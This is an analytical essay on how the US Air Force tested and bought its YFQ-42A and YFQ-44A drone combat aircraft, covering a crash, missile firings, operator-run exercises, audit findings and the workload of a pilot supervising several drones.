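| 6 April | YFQ-42A crashes | Flight autonomy | One aircraft lost |
| April | Air Force operators fly the YFQ-44A at Edwards | Flight autonomy and ground handling | "A series" of sorties |
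| July | YFQ-44A fires a missile | Aircraft and weapon | One missile |
| July | YFQ-44A exercise at Creech | Servicing, loading and relaunch | "Multiple" sorties |
| October | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | Mission autonomy and the link to the pilot | One flight |
| November | YFQ-42A fires a missile | Aircraft and weapon | One missile |
| December | Both types go to Emerald Flag | All three, within a larger force | Four aircraft |

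Before the June contracts, the best-described test of mission autonomy was the four-hour flight with Sidekick, Collins's software. Airforce Technology reported that a ground operator managed the aircraft and Sidekick gave it precise commands. Collins said the software performed "various combat-relevant tasks" but did not name them or say how well it did. On 13 February, Shield AI still expected to begin flights on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

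The crash happened shortly after take-off and injured nobody. General Atomics traced it to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flying after safety reviews and software changes (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls, so an autopilot with the wrong figure can move them far too much or too little. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

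If the manufacturer's explanation is right, the crash is evidence about flight autonomy, not about whether the mission software makes good tactical decisions. It also shows why testers can't concentrate only on the learned part of such a system, since a flight autonomy failure can destroy the aircraft however good its tactical agent is. The aircraft was one of several "production-representative" jets already in low-rate production, according to Defense Daily's *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*.

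Nobody outside the programme can calculate a loss rate, because the Air Force has not published the number of flights. If there was one loss in 100 flights, the true rate could be as high as one in 21, at 95 per cent confidence. With one loss in 1,000 flights, the limit would be about one in 211. A tester who knew the number of flights would still have to decide how far those flown with the old autopilot count as evidence about the corrected one.

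Crews built up to the missile firings in stages. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that crews could check handling and collect flight data. Crews then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon. In July the YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a target that existed only as data (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November the YFQ-42A fired one from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*).

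A firing of this kind can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and receives its launch data, but not that the aircraft's own sensors would have found a real enemy or that the missile would have hit it. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the July firing let the team check its digital models against actual data. A single shot is useful for this because one clear disagreement would be enough to expose a bad model. The firings are much weaker evidence about mission autonomy. The Air Force says a human operator decides on every weapon release, so the software did not have to judge whether to shoot.

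Two tests in October came closer to exercising tactics: the F-22 pilot's flight with one YFQ-44A and the long-range practice with several CCAs that Shield AI described. But neither the Air Force nor Shield AI published a measure of success, and both tests took place four months after the production contracts.

### Operators before the testers have finished

The Air Force created the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis, to work out how combat units should use CCAs. In April its airmen flew the YFQ-44A at Edwards with support from the 412th Test Wing. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* describes this as the first time operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, had independently controlled a CCA prototype.

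The operators used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and give the aircraft tasks in flight. An Anduril executive said a handful of maintainers with only a couple of days' training could prepare the jet for its next sortie, according to Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone*. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to check by timing a turnaround.

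In July the unit took YFQ-44As to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days to practise operating from dispersed sites. Airmen serviced and refuelled the jets, loaded them with inert missiles and relaunched them, while crewed aircraft flew nearby. They also measured how much equipment and how many people a remote base would need (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026).

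AFOTEC, the Air Force's independent operational test centre, sent a team to watch. In a conventional operational test, AFOTEC plans the missions, decides what to measure and reports at the end. Under AFOTEC's new rapid process, the unit plans and runs the exercise for its own purposes, and AFOTEC's team collects and analyses whatever data it can use. Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, the centre's commander, said the rapid process could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

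The process gives testers evidence that a flight test over Edwards would not. If a missile is awkward to load in the heat, or a remote base needs twice the expected equipment, somebody can change the design or the plan before the Air Force has hundreds of aircraft. A few trials can also measure logistics fairly well. Suppose a crew turns the jet around 12 times, and the times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The average is then accurate to within about 13 minutes at 95 per cent confidence. Twelve simulated fights, recorded only as wins and losses, would give a much less precise estimate of how well the tactics work.

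In return, AFOTEC gives up control of the test conditions. A commander focused on training will not usually repeat a mission eight times while changing one condition, fly the missions in random order, or allow jamming that would disrupt the session. Developers may also correct the software overnight, which helps the exercise but makes it harder to combine results from different days.

AFOTEC's people still write their own analysis, but they are less independent because a unit whose purpose is to speed up CCAs chooses what they see. The unit's members are also unusual operators. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said that he and the colleague with whom he started the unit had both been weapons-school instructors with experience of operational testing. Such people are excellent at finding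 new uses for an aircraft, but they may also work around a confusing display that the "typical military users" for whom the law requires an operational test could not.

AFOTEC could recover part of what it loses, without taking over the exercise, by asking the unit to include a few fixed missions each day, keep the software unchanged during them, and record every attempt, including those the operators abandoned. There is no public information on whether it did any of this at Creech. Exercises used this way could help testers decide what to examine in a later, formal test. They would be a poor substitute for that test, because AFOTEC can't measure how CCAs cope with conditions the unit never chose to practise.

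### Emerald Flag

The largest of these events, Emerald Flag, had only just begun in early December. The 96th Test Wing at Eglin has led the exercise since 2020, with an emphasis on the networks that connect aircraft and commanders. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida to take part. They thought crewed chase planes must have accompanied the drones, since civil regulators restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly.

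Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first live test of the whole chain of steps in a CCA mission, with older and newer crewed fighters attacking alongside. He expected it to be small. He hoped such events would build "intangibles like trust in the CCA", and thought lessons about these intangibles would be as valuable as finding out whether the radio and the target button worked.

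Pilots need to fly with CCAs to form an opinion of them, but an exercise meant to build trust can easily succeed whether or not the aircraft deserve that trust. Testers would do better to start with the radio and the button, because those can visibly fail. Either way, outsiders will have difficulty judging the result because they won't be able to compare it with what the Air Force intended. An Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and would release only "limited details" afterwards. There are good military reasons for this secrecy.

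### The argument for buying early

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is responsible for the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that putting operators and buyers together lets them "trade operational risk with acquisition risk". Waiting for complete test results reduces acquisition risk, which is the danger of paying for aircraft that need expensive changes. But it also increases the operational risk that squadrons go to war without aircraft they could have had.

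How much buying early costs depends on what goes wrong. If *q* is the probability that the early aircraft need changes, and *r* the cost of those changes as a share of the purchase price, the expected extra cost is

*extra cost* = *q* × *r* × *purchase price*.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the aircraft will need changes costing a fifth of their price. Buying early then adds 6 per cent to the expected cost of the batch, which many commanders would gladly pay to have the aircraft two years sooner. If the fault is in the mission software, and the new standard for connecting it works as intended, *r* could be small for each aircraft, but if the jet has too little range, electrical power or room for sensors, *r* could be close to 1.

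The first 150 aircraft are 15 per cent of the planned fleet, so most of the money is still uncommitted and later batches can benefit from testing. The Air Force also appears to recognise how much work remains. According to Stassis, its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $1.37 billion for research and development, more than the $996.5 million to buy CCAs and the $150 million for advance purchases combined.

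This is a reasonable case for buying some airframes, but a weaker one for giving them to squadrons as combat-ready. The saving from early production comes mainly from opening factories and training people, which can be done without relying on the mission software before testers have measured its performance.

### Auditors, testers and Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) suggested Congress might consider whether the Air Force had adequately planned for testing CCAs in large numbers. The four jets at Emerald Flag were too few for such a test. The brief also says that training would take place virtually, so the aircraft would fly less than crewed fighters. That saves money on maintenance, but squadrons will also have fewer flights in which a rare fault could appear, and may first encounter it in a war.

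The House passed a defence bill that would cut nearly $137 million from CCA research and development, about a tenth of the request. The cut could leave less money for finishing the software and the tests, though it would not directly slow the purchase of aircraft.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the latest yearly audit of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, came out two weeks after the contracts. It found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took the Pentagon's "middle tier" route for fast prototyping between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technologies. Seven of the eight programmes on this route that GAO examined in 2026 still had technologies that needed more development. GAO recommended that fast programmes begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO did not assess CCA individually, so the audit's warning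 is based on other weapons. By GAO's standard, the Air Force was right to separate the mission software from the aircraft, but letting the jets' delivery dates set the software's deadline would be a mistake.

The Army's augmented-reality headset shows what happens when *r* is close to 1. GAO reported in June that the Army had produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and could not be fixed with new software. The Army will store them, except for some it may use in tests. The example is extreme, since auditors have more reason to describe early purchases that failed than ones that worked.

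A closer comparison is the MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft the Navy is buying to refuel its carrier jets. The Navy wanted to base its production decision on an early assessment with a prototype that Boeing owned, paid for and operated. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, called this assessment inadequate. The prototype differed from the planned aircraft in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and network design. Boeing also flew it from its own ground station, not the one the fleet would use.

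In 2023 the Pentagon's Inspector General warned that starting production before testing ended risked higher costs and delays. The Navy started production anyway, according to Legis1, which tracks legislation. The programme has since had delays, but the Navy blames production problems, schedule changes and a strike, so the delays do not prove the Inspector General right.

The CCA evidence is better than the MQ-25's was because the Air Force flew jets it calls representative of production, and its own airmen operated one of the two types before the contracts. But the objection about the ground station still applies. The operators in April used a laptop on the ground, while in combat a fighter pilot will direct CCAs from the cockpit, and no Air Force pilot had publicly done this with either production design before October. The objection applies even more strongly to the mission software, because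 the companies are still competing to supply it.

### A supervisor with too much to watch

On 1 December Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned about the mental load on the person in that cockpit. He said that operators in general were already overwhelmed, and that with CCAs "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wanted decisions about where to point and what to shoot to become largely intuitive. His office also oversees testing, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem in a programme it is buying, but his warning was a judgement rather than a measurement.

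The Air Force hasn't made clear how many CCAs one person will direct. Trevithick cites earlier suggestions ranging from three per crewed fighter to eight. A simple calculation shows why the number matters. If each of *n* aircraft needs a decision every *T* seconds on average, and each decision takes *s* seconds, the share of the pilot's time that they use is

*load* = *n* × *s* / *T*.

Suppose each aircraft needs a decision once a minute and the pilot takes eight seconds to make it. Three aircraft would take up 40 per cent of his time. Eight would need 107 per cent, so he could not keep up even if he had nothing else to do. Long delays would begin with fewer than eight. If the requests arrive at random, each would wait less than three seconds on average with three aircraft, but about 16 seconds with six. The waits would be longer still because he also has to fly his own fighter and stay alive.

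Flight autonomy and automatic limits have to keep the jets from hitting the ground or each other whether or not the supervising pilot is watching. But he is supposed to check every weapon release, and he will do that much less reliably if he is approving targets to clear a queue than if he has time to look. The best evidence for human supervision of learned agents comes from the X-62A, where the safety pilots were aboard the aircraft and watched one agent at a time.

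Letting the software make more decisions without asking the pilot would reduce his workload, but it would also give more responsibility to the mission autonomy, about which the Air Force has published the least evidence. The software could instead send him less data, but someone would have to decide what to leave out, and a filter that simplifies his display could also hide the only sign that a target is wrong.

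DOT&E wrote in its latest annual report that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and promised to support better ones. A team testing supervision can also measure whether pilots catch mistakes. It could have squadron pilots direct one, three and eight simulated CCAs, insert a few wrong targets without warning, and count how many the pilots reject. Simulation suits this test because it measures the pilot's attention, and the pilot is real. Cropsey also wants crews to make their errors in virtual trials before anyone risks a life. If pilots reject nearly every wrong target with one aircraft but miss half with eight, a safety case built on flights like the one in October, with one F-22 pilot and one YFQ-44A, would not apply to the formation the Air Force plans to use.
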